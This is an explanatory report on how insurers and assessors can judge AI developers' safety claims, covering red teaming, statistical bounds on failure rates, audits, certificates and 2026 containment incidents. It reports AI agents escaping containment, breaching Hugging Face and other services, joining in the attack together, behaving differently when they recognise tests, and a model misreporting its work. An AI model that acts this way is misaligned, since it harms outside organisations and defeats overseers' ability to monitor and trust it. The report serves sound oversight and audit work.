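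In red teaming, testers try to make the agent misbehave, for instance by sending it a forged invoice. One success proves that a weakness exists, but a lack of successes proves much less, because it depends on the testers' skill, time and tools. A red team's success rate also does not give the failure rate in ordinary use, since the testers deliberately choose the worst cases. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape its research environment. This is a better test than using weaker models, because newer models may be able to escape a containment system that held against older ones.

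Fault injection, which Trout and colleagues call chaos testing, means breaking part of the system on purpose. The tester might switch off the monitor or withdraw the agent's password halfway through a job, then watch whether the agent stops, asks for help or looks for another way in. This shows whether the backup safeguards work, but only for faults that somebody thought to try. Fault injection could test a claim OpenAI makes about Control Room, the system it announced in November 2026 for stopping models across its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that model output stops if the system goes down. An outside tester could take the system offline during a harmless run and check whether output stops and how quickly.

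### How much a clean record proves

The chance of 1,000 clean tests in the earlier example came from the formula (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the proportion of tasks on which a system fails and n is the number of independent trials. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%, and any higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely. For large n, the bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the bound is therefore about 1 in 1,000.

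The table applies the formula to a system that handles 10 million tasks a year.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The last column shows upper limits, and the true failure rate may be far lower. But even 300,000 trials are too few for an insurer that needs to rule out more than one failure a year. Thirty million one-minute trials would take about three weeks with 1,000 copies of the system running in parallel. If each trial took eight hours, like much of the work companies now want to give agents, the same test would take 27 years. For long tasks, it is usually more practical to limit what the agent can access, so that the assessor can tolerate a higher failure rate.

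The formula also holds only if the developer reports every trial. If a system's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 tasks, a batch of 3,000 trials will contain no failures about 5% of the time, so a developer that runs ten batches has a 40% chance of getting at least one failure-free batch to publish. A similar problem arises if the developer finds one failure, fixes it and reports only the later trials. The fix may have worked, but the repaired system is a new one and needs 3,000 new trials. If the developer leaves the system unchanged and counts the failure, the bound rises to about 1 in 630.

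### Tests that the model recognises

The calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test, can break that assumption. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the 3,000 trials as tests and never oversteps in those. Only the other 300 are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, so the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If it recognises all of them, the clean record gives no bound.

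Developers take seriously the problem that models may recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, quoted by Hindustan Times, that this possibility "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress.

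Awareness of a test can also make an AI system behave worse, so test results can overstate a danger as well as understate it. OpenAI found that, in July, most agents already had the answer to their task but kept attacking Hugging Face because they had concluded that the scoring would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scoring did not check this. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, similarly concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be working out how the scorer operated.

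A developer can estimate the effect by running the same tasks twice, once as an obvious test and once with every sign of a test removed, and comparing the failure rates. It can also count how often a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, mentions being tested. If the count falls, the model may be recognising fewer tests, or recognising just as many without mentioning it. OpenAI recommends not showing the chain of thought to the automated graders that score models in training, to avoid teaching models to hide their reasoning.

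Several other assumptions can fail too:

- **Someone notices every failure.** If a monitor catches only 60% of failures, 3,000 trials without an alert support a bound of 1 in 600.
- **The trials are independent.** If a tester runs 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the outcome depends mostly on the scenario, the evidence is worth closer to 30 trials than 3,000. The bound is then about 1 in 10. Agents can also influence one another. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the July attack.
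- **The tasks resemble real work.** OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July evaluation, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group. A test made up of solvable tasks would have missed the conditions that led to the breach. Length matters as well, since OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, though extra training helped.
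- **The set-up matches.** When OpenAI added the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in normal use, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the July evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold. That is good news for an insurer of OpenAI's customers, but a test of the public product says little about a research model running without those protections.

### Checking the documents against the incidents

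Assessors can use the incidents of 2026 to compare what developers wrote about their controls with what happened. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services, which OpenAI did not name (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's timeline dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May and the start of the Hugging Face breach to 11 July. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the activity came on 19 July, eight days into the breach and 54 days after the first internet access. By then Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack, and had announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the activity to the breach on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

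An internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the people who led the response to a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. A better monitor would not fix these failures. Assessors should therefore ask for records of near misses as well as breaches, including the name of the person who received each report and the date they acted.

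Anthropic's case shows why an empty incident log can mislead. After OpenAI's disclosure, other companies searched their own systems, and Anthropic found that its agents had also broken out of a supposedly isolated testing space, Hindustan Times reports. Google and Meta made similar discoveries. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates Anthropic's disclosure to 30 July and traces the misconfigured evaluations back to April. A log that Anthropic showed an underwriter in June might have omitted these breaches without any intent to deceive. It is therefore useful to ask when a company last searched its old records and what it searched for. Further tests of the model would not have revealed the fault, because it lay partly in how people had set up the tests.

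An assessor can estimate how many incidents a company's log is missing by comparing it with a list that outsiders compiled independently. Suppose the company has logged 40 incidents and outsiders have found 20, ten of which are also in the log. The log contains half of the outsiders' incidents, so it probably contains about half of all incidents, which makes the total about 80. The two lists together cover 50, leaving about 30 that neither side has found. The true total is probably higher, because serious incidents are easier for both sides to spot, which inflates the overlap.

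Outsiders have compiled lists of incidents involving OpenAI. By late September, Reuters had counted more than 15 disclosed over two months by the company, researchers and Australia's prime minister. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The two counts may use different definitions, and the second is an allegation in a lawsuit, but each incident on either list should have an entry in OpenAI's log.

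OpenAI detected its next major escape much faster. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a research model in training reached the internet on 20 September. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The article also reports that OpenAI replayed the July incident through its new monitors and got an alert about 30 minutes after the escape. The September detection is stronger evidence because the monitors faced something new. OpenAI had used what it learned in July to improve its monitoring of that kind of behaviour, so the replay may overstate how well the new monitors work.

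The model's run did not halt automatically, and OpenAI staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI admitted to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Yet in August it had published a rule that, for its most severe alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Assessors could ask whether the September alert fell under that rule. If it did, staff missed the deadline by about two hours, less than a month after OpenAI announced it.

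Control Room addresses part of this failure. OpenAI claims that Control Room can end a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but an insurer needs to count from the moment the model leaves its scope. If detection took 15 minutes, as it did in September, and the decision took the full 30 minutes, the model would be outside its scope for about 46 minutes before it was stopped. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room, and no figures for how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops followed false alarms.

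OpenAI's two pauses give mixed support to the claim that a developer will stop when its own tests fail. After July it suspended some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned runs for longer, while smaller runs and product work continued. It announced the second pause on 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) links this pause to reports of agents misbehaving on government websites. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) cites OpenAI's incident report, which attributes it to a model's escape five days earlier. The incident report is the better source for the company's reasons. On either account, OpenAI paused after something had gone wrong outside the company, not because a model had crossed a threshold set in advance.

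OpenAI's condition for restarting was also too loose for anyone outside the company to check. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Training restarted on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. A tester could verify that restriction. An assessor would also want to know whether the automatic stop that failed in September was working when training restarted, since OpenAI did not announce Control Room until November.

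OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra during development is better evidence. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users, according to Hindustan Times. Here an internal finding about control changed a commercial decision before the public had the model. To use this as evidence about the next release, an assessor needs Astra's score, the score it needed, and the date OpenAI chose that threshold. If OpenAI chose the threshold after seeing the score, the decision reflects the judgement of the people in charge at the time, who could judge differently when a competitor is about to launch.

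## Judging an independent audit

OpenAI could supply the score and threshold behind its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, but an assessor would have to take OpenAI's word for them. A third-party auditor with enough access could check the records and publish a conclusion for others to use. The value of that conclusion depends on what the auditor examined and the terms of the audit.

Brundage and colleagues give an example of the conclusion a modest audit might reach. After three weeks of testing through an API (the interface customers' software uses to send requests to a model), the auditor "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This is a much weaker claim than saying that hackers can't misuse the company's models, though a hurried reader might confuse the two.

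Developers keep many systems besides the one the auditor examined, including research models that never leave the company, previews for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor can be right about the flagship model and miss a more dangerous one, such as the research model behind most of OpenAI's July breach. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, a sound finding about one part that misleads readers about the whole. An auditor can make the same mistake by testing settings that the company later changes, by testing components separately when the danger lies in how they work together, or by inspecting a well-defended product while the model's weights are stored on a poorly defended research cluster.

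The reader also needs to know who decided what "reliably" means. An auditor can judge a developer against the law, industry practice or the developer's own policy, and Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has yet agreed on detailed criteria. They add that companies' own frameworks often set a very high bar for what counts as an unacceptable risk. A finding that a company followed its policy may therefore mean little, though it means more if the auditor wrote down the questions, measures and passing marks before seeing any results.

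API access is usually "black-box" access, in which the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. "Gray-box" access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities of the words in its output, and "white-box" access adds the weights and the design. None of these includes training data, source code, logs or the minutes of safety meetings, so the auditor must negotiate for those separately. Three weeks is also generous by current standards. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators often get only days, and lose some of that time to faulty interfaces, limits on requests, and models that the developer updates during a test.

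Auditors should list everything the developer refused to show them. In financial auditing, an unjustified refusal counts against the client, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to adopt the same rule. A developer's control over publication can matter as much as its control over access, so if the public gets only a summary, the auditor should confirm in writing that the summary is fair.

"Found no evidence" is a weak audit conclusion, because an auditor who looked at very little could honestly write it. For a deeper audit, the paper gives the example of a positive statement that the auditor reran the company's own capability tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. A good conclusion also specifies the model version, safety settings and tools it covers, and stops applying when the developer changes them.

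### The four assurance levels

Brundage wrote the paper with 47 co-authors while at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits of AI developers. The paper's AI Assurance Levels measure how confident an auditor is in its conclusions, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

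| Level | Duration | Access to models | Rough cost | Feasible when, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Black-box, several versions of one system | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Gray-box, the key systems | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, all models | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
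| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | White-box, plus checks on the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The paper calls its cost estimates very uncertain, and the dates for the top two levels assumed large investments would begin soon. The earlier claim that a model "will not act outside its permissions" shows how the levels differ in practice.

At AAL-1, the auditor puts forbidden files within the model's reach, reads its chain of thought, and repeats the test with the safety filters switched off. The auditor also interviews a few key staff and reads the documents the company provides. But if the company says that its internal copies of the model have the same permissions as the public product, the auditor largely has to believe it. An AAL-1 audit can reveal dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests. It can also reveal glaring gaps in the company's documents,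 but not that staff ignore what the documents say. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as the minimum for frontier AI in general.

An AAL-2 auditor draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence. They compare the written permissions with logs of real runs, read records of past incidents and release decisions, and interview engineers as well as managers. They also rerun some of the company's tests and confirm that the tested model is the one in use. These checks can expose sloppiness and selective reporting. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, for example those that have released a system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the best.

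An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively lying. As an invented example, suppose a developer ran 100 of its 10,000 internal jobs without a monitor. An auditor who checks 50 jobs at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one of them, and would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance. If the developer left those jobs off the list the auditor samples from, a sample of any size would miss them.

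AAL-3 is meant to catch that kind of omission. Auditors stay for years, may examine any system or decision, and monitor the company's models continuously. They also compare the company's total computing power with the jobs it declares, so that a large secret training run would show up as unexplained use. They have to assume that their monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. An oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the auditors' work.

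AAL-4 auditors assume that the company may be trying to deceive them. Several teams with no shared dependencies inspect sites without warning, check the hardware for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. This level is intended for uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China. A wholly new method of evasion or a compromised chip supplier could still defeat the auditors. The paper recommends that leading developers run trials of AAL-3 and later AAL-4, but doesn't yet propose requiring either.

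### Where existing tests fall on the scale

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026. They count among the first audits at that level METR's review of a pilot report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. METR examined Anthropic's methods and evidence. It also read an unredacted version of a related safety document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

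The paper doesn't assign separate levels to Apollo Research, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but if AAL-1 was the highest level any audit had reached, none of them had exceeded it. AISI and CAISI tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, with more access than the public gets, and found problems that the developers then fixed. In the deepest trials that the authors knew of, METR and Apollo received API access, some private documents, versions of a model without its usual refusals, written assurances from the company, and one staff interview. The paper's authors include three people from METR and two from Apollo, so these organisations helped grade their own field, though the paper gave it the lowest grade on the scale.

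All this testing required the developers' consent. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to outside evaluation, but only if they can find qualified evaluators.

### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

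Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted material. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, so METR's terms probably came from hard bargaining.

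Other evaluators of Anthropic have weaker rights than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. An insurer could easily mistake SecureBio's review for the same kind of evidence as METR's, since both groups are non-profits evaluating the same company.

OpenAI signed agreements in November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to check the four claims about subversion described earlier. It will publish two reports, with a list of the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, which METR's terms at Anthropic might not allow.

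One of Apollo's terms could hide a great deal, because it bars Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, but the logs for that week are missing. If OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can disclose only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, which readers should treat as a warning.

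OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement on outside auditors that it signed in September. Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, because OpenAI bases access on what each evaluation needs instead of giving evaluators the same access as an employee. Zvi seems right on this point, since four narrow investigations can leave most of the company unexamined even if each goes deep.

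Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that large banks get rotating teams of resident examiners, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". AISI, for comparison, has more than 100 technical staff. METR's access at Anthropic is close to what AAL-2 requires, but the work will reach that level only if six people have time to rerun tests and check samples as well as read what Anthropic gives them. Both companies' evaluators report mainly to the public, after redaction. Brundage and colleagues also want the full version of an audit to reach the developer's board and, in some cases, its regulators, so an assessor should ask who receives the full version.

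### When the client picks the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators. Some of the best evidence on how this can affect an audit comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules looked strict in other ways. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

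Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, picked at random, entered a new scheme with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
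- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system and reported paying auditors about 24,000 rupees on average. Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all of them.

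Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit, and many of these readings clustered just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

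The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and auditors could still win more work by being known as lenient if they weren't assigned at random.

Credit ratings offer a second warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that created complex bonds paid the agencies that rated them. Duflo and colleagues summarise a study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bonds backed by bundles of loans. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these bonds more accurately than the team closer to the business, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. A lack of skill therefore can't explain the agency's errors. A study by Strobl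 and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where the companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

In 2008 New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to be paid upfront. This made their fees less dependent on the result, but an agency still had reason to please a client who might hire it again. AI evaluators face the same pressure even when developers don't pay them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the non-profits evaluating Anthropic's models would use their own funds. That removes one source of bias, but they need access to the models for most of their work, and the developer can end that access.

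Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, raises more doubts. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives owning no shares and receiving no funding as examples of the independence expected of Anthropic's evaluators. Faculty evidently does not meet that standard. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. An auditor in that position risks losing its consulting fees as well as its audit fee if it upsets the client.

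### Changing who chooses and pays

In an AI version of the Gujarat scheme, developers would pay into a common fund. An outside body, perhaps a regulator or a group of insurers, would assign an auditor to each developer and send a second team to repeat part of the auditor's work. Brundage and colleagues see promise in having insurers or regulators pay auditors, but don't recommend any one arrangement because there is little evidence on how well such arrangements work.

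Developers can object that an auditor they didn't choose might leak their secrets, especially if it also works for a competitor. Companies already manage this risk in mergers by using a "clean team", which reads the other side's confidential files but takes no part in decisions that the information could distort. A developer could also exclude auditors with a declared conflict of interest before the draw, provided it gave its reasons.

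A shortage of experts is a more serious difficulty. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time for specialist organisations that evaluate frontier AI. A random draw could send biosecurity experts to judge a system for stopping rogue agents. One remedy is to draw only the lead auditor at random and let it hire specialists. But if just three organisations can lead an audit, each will expect to meet the same developers again, and random assignment will do little to discourage leniency. Small auditors also struggle to avoid depending on one client. Other professions often set the warning level at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from a single client. An auditor that earns $1 million from one developer would need nearly $7 million in total fees to stay below 15%.

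The expense of audits is a weaker objection. In an invented example, six developers each have a $1 million AAL-2 audit every year, and a second team repeats a fifth of each audit for $200,000. The total is $7.2 million a year, which Anthropic earned in under two hours at its average rate for the first nine months of 2026. The larger burdens are engineers' time and any delay to a release.

Security deserves more weight, because a thief could exploit each person with deep access. To reduce the risk, auditors can work on site, on monitored company devices, with no single person seeing everything. Anthropic and AISI have also tried software that lets an evaluator test a model while keeping each side's secrets hidden from the other, though only on small models outside commercial use. Much of the work at AAL-2 doesn't require the model's weights, so the risk of their theft doesn't justify withholding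 incident records.

Repeat checks would also be harder than in Gujarat, where both teams measured the same pollutants with the same equipment. Two skilled red teams can attack the same model and get different results. A second team would do better to rerun fixed tests on a stored copy of the model, or to check the same sample of logs. Another idea from Gujarat requires no reform. If a developer's reported results repeatedly fall just inside its own limits, assessors should ask to see the raw data.

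### An audit or a guided tour

On a guided tour, the developer decides what the visitor sees and how the visit ends. These questions help to tell whether an auditor had more freedom than that:

1. Who chose the auditor, who paid, and what else does the auditor sell to the developer?
2. Did the auditor pick which models, logs and employees to examine, and did the choice include models in internal use?
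3. Did the auditor rerun any of the developer's tests and confirm that the tested version was the one in use?
4. Could staff speak to the auditor in private, and could the auditor publish what they said?
5. What did the developer refuse to show, and did the auditor list the refusals?
6. Could the developer delay, cut or block the report, and who has read the full version?
7. Has a second team repeated any of the work?
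8. Which changes would make the conclusion lapse, and has the developer made any of them since?

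## Reading standards and certificates

Many people who rely on an audit never read the auditor's report. They see a certificate or a badge on a website and have to work out what the auditor checked. The badge looks the same whether the auditor examined one chatbot or the whole company.

### The chain behind a certificate

A certificate normally involves four organisations. A standards body writes the requirements, an accreditation body confirms that certifying bodies are competent and impartial, a certifying body examines the company, and the company displays the result. For example, the standards bodies ISO and IEC jointly published ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, in 2023. ANAB, an American accreditation body, granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024 and accredited the accounting firm Sensiba in May 2025, according to Sensiba. Sensiba can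 now certify a company's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which the company governs its AI.

Any of the four can weaken the certificate. The standards body may ask for documents when it should ask for results. The certifying body may be unaccredited, which means no outsider has confirmed its competence. Even an accredited one may be lenient with a company that chose and pays it, as many of Gujarat's auditors were. Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports, which cover a supplier's general security controls. The certified company may submit its safest product and then display the badge beside everything it sells.

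ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) adds to the general rules for certifying bodies, with requirements on conflicts of interest, staff competence, audit length and the suspension of certificates. The British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), explains that the market was new and needed its own competence criteria. But the standard came out only in July 2025, two months after ANAB accredited Sensiba. An assessor who receives an older certificate should ask whether the certifying body has since shown that it meets the new requirements. The question is worth asking about recent certificates too, because ISO/IEC states only that accreditation bodies "can" use the document as their criteria.

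### Four standards side by side

Trout and colleagues published the main comparison of AI standards. According to their disclaimer, three of them, including the lead author, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which owns one of the four standards compared. The title page lists four AIUC employees. They say they applied the same criteria to every standard and noted the drawbacks of AIUC's own, AIUC-1, but their affiliation could still have influenced their choice of criteria.

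| Standard | Issuer | What it covers | Revised | Certificate available | Passing depends on measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | How an organisation manages any machine-learning system | Probably every five years | Yes | No |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, the US government's standards agency | Risks from any machine-learning system, with a separate profile for generative AI | Every few years | No | No |
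| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit | Mainly the cybersecurity of systems built on language models | Unknown | Yes | No |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, a start-up | AI agents that businesses deploy | Quarterly | Yes | Yes |

The differences in revision cycle reflect a trade-off between detail and stability. AI capabilities change markedly every few months, so a standard with detailed technical instructions needs constant revision, while one revised every five years has to stay abstract. Detailed instructions give an underwriter more information, but the certified company has to keep up with changing requirements, and a certificate issued in spring may be based on different requirements from one issued in autumn.

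### What each standard does about fabricated answers

Language models sometimes state invented facts with confidence, a fault engineers call hallucination. For example, a bank's chatbot might tell customers that the bank has waived a fee when it hasn't.

ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't mention hallucinations. Its most relevant control would require a bank that uses a chatbot, for example, to define and document how it verifies and validates the system. The bank could find in testing that 4% of the chatbot's answers about fees are false, record the figure and in principle keep its certificate, because the standard sets no maximum error rate.

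STAR for AI relies on a list of controls, the AI Controls Matrix, which includes a general control for validating outputs. That control covers false answers along with every other invalid output but doesn't prescribe a remedy. NIST's profile for generative AI specifically addresses false answers, which it calls "confabulation", and recommends safeguards to measure and reduce them. But the bank can't get a certificate for following these recommendations.

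AIUC-1 has three requirements on the subject. The bank must have safeguards such as fact-checking or citations, outside experts must test for false answers at least every three months, and the bank must have a plan for false answers that cost customers substantial sums. Trout and colleagues describe AIUC-1 as the only one of the four that requires set scores for certification. Yet the requirements that AIUC supplied with its *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), include no maximum rate of false answers. AIUC keeps a fuller list of evidence online, so a pass mark may exist elsewhere. Until an insurer has seen a pass mark, it can't tell whether a chatbot that is wrong 4% of the time would pass.

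### Certificates and the most capable models

None of the four standards was designed mainly to address the risk that a frontier model escapes its developer's control. ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework apply to all kinds of machine learning, including the recommendation systems of the 2010s. STAR for AI deals mostly with cybersecurity. AIUC-1 covers deployed agents but has no controls for the company that made the underlying model. A developer can therefore hold a valid certificate that provides almost no evidence about its most capable model.

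Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The certificate is evidence that Anthropic had assigned responsibilities and written procedures for managing AI, but not of how often a Claude model exceeds its permissions. ISO certificates normally run for three years, so Anthropic presumably still held this one in April 2026, when it began the misconfigured evaluations in which its agents breached three outside organisations. The breaches don't prove that the certificate was worthless, since a well-run management system can still produce a bad test set-up, but an underwriter would have been wrong to treat it as proof of containment.

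An assessor needs separate evidence about a developer's model and about a customer's deployment of it. A customer's certificate is no substitute for evidence about the model. AIUC-1 requires safeguards against the use of an agent for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the main evidence it calls for on both is the model developer's own test results. If a bank's agent runs on a Claude model, the bank's certificate therefore relies mainly on Anthropic's own tests of what the model can do in these areas. AIUC has also warned the Financial Stability Board against assuming that a developer's certificates and model tests show that a bank has set up its own agent safely.

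Standards bodies are still far from closing the gap. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards organisations, have concentrated on the "high-risk" systems that the EU's AI Act regulates, such as software for screening job applicants, so their standards concern particular uses of AI more than the underlying models. The joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI produced ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for certifiers. NIST has begun an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which is the most relevant of these efforts to controllability. In 2025 it also released a draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, which Zeltser classes as guidance without a certificate. Trout and colleagues also mention NIST's "Zero Drafts", an attempt to meet industry's demand for faster standards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses frontier models directly, but developers sign it and don't obtain a certificate.

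### AIUC-1 and the company that owns it

AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* puts its total funding at about €47 million. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early Anthropic employee, and another co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, was METR's chief operating officer. An assessor who wants independent evidence about agents that run on Anthropic's models should know about these ties, though they don't discredit the standard.

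The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 active requirements covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so a certificate should state which release it is based on. Once a year, an outside auditor reviews the company's controls, including the agent's production code, settings and logs. AIUC itself runs the technical tests every quarter, reviews the auditor's material and issues the certificate.

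TecnoAndroid reports that an agent faces about 5,000 tests, covering false answers, data leaks and attempts to trick it into ignoring its restrictions. If an agent passed 5,000 independent tests, the formula given earlier would put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 1 in 1,700. But the tests cover different kinds of failure, and if only 500 of them checked for unauthorised actions, the upper bound for those would be about 1 in 170. Like other red teaming, the tests don't measure how often an agent fails in ordinary work.

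Several requirements concern controllability. The company must restrict the agent to approved tools, cap its transactions, log its actions, and have outsiders test whether it can exceed its authority. But a way for users to pause or stop the agent falls under a requirement that AIUC lists as optional, and human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control. The mandatory failure plans may include a way to freeze the system, but two certified agents could still differ greatly in how easily anyone can stop them.

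Most of the certified companies named in public sell business software. They include BlackLine, which automates finance work (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*), and Ada, which sells customer-service agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Ada* (2025) describes AIUC-1 as covering "a specific AI system or product". Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to submit.

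AIUC also decides who may audit against its standard. By contrast, when Sensiba audits against ISO/IEC 42001, it answers to ANAB, which doesn't own that standard. Sensiba (2026) reports that it received full accreditation for AIUC-1 in November 2026, after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, a maker of customer-service AI. Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind also belong to AIUC's group of auditors.

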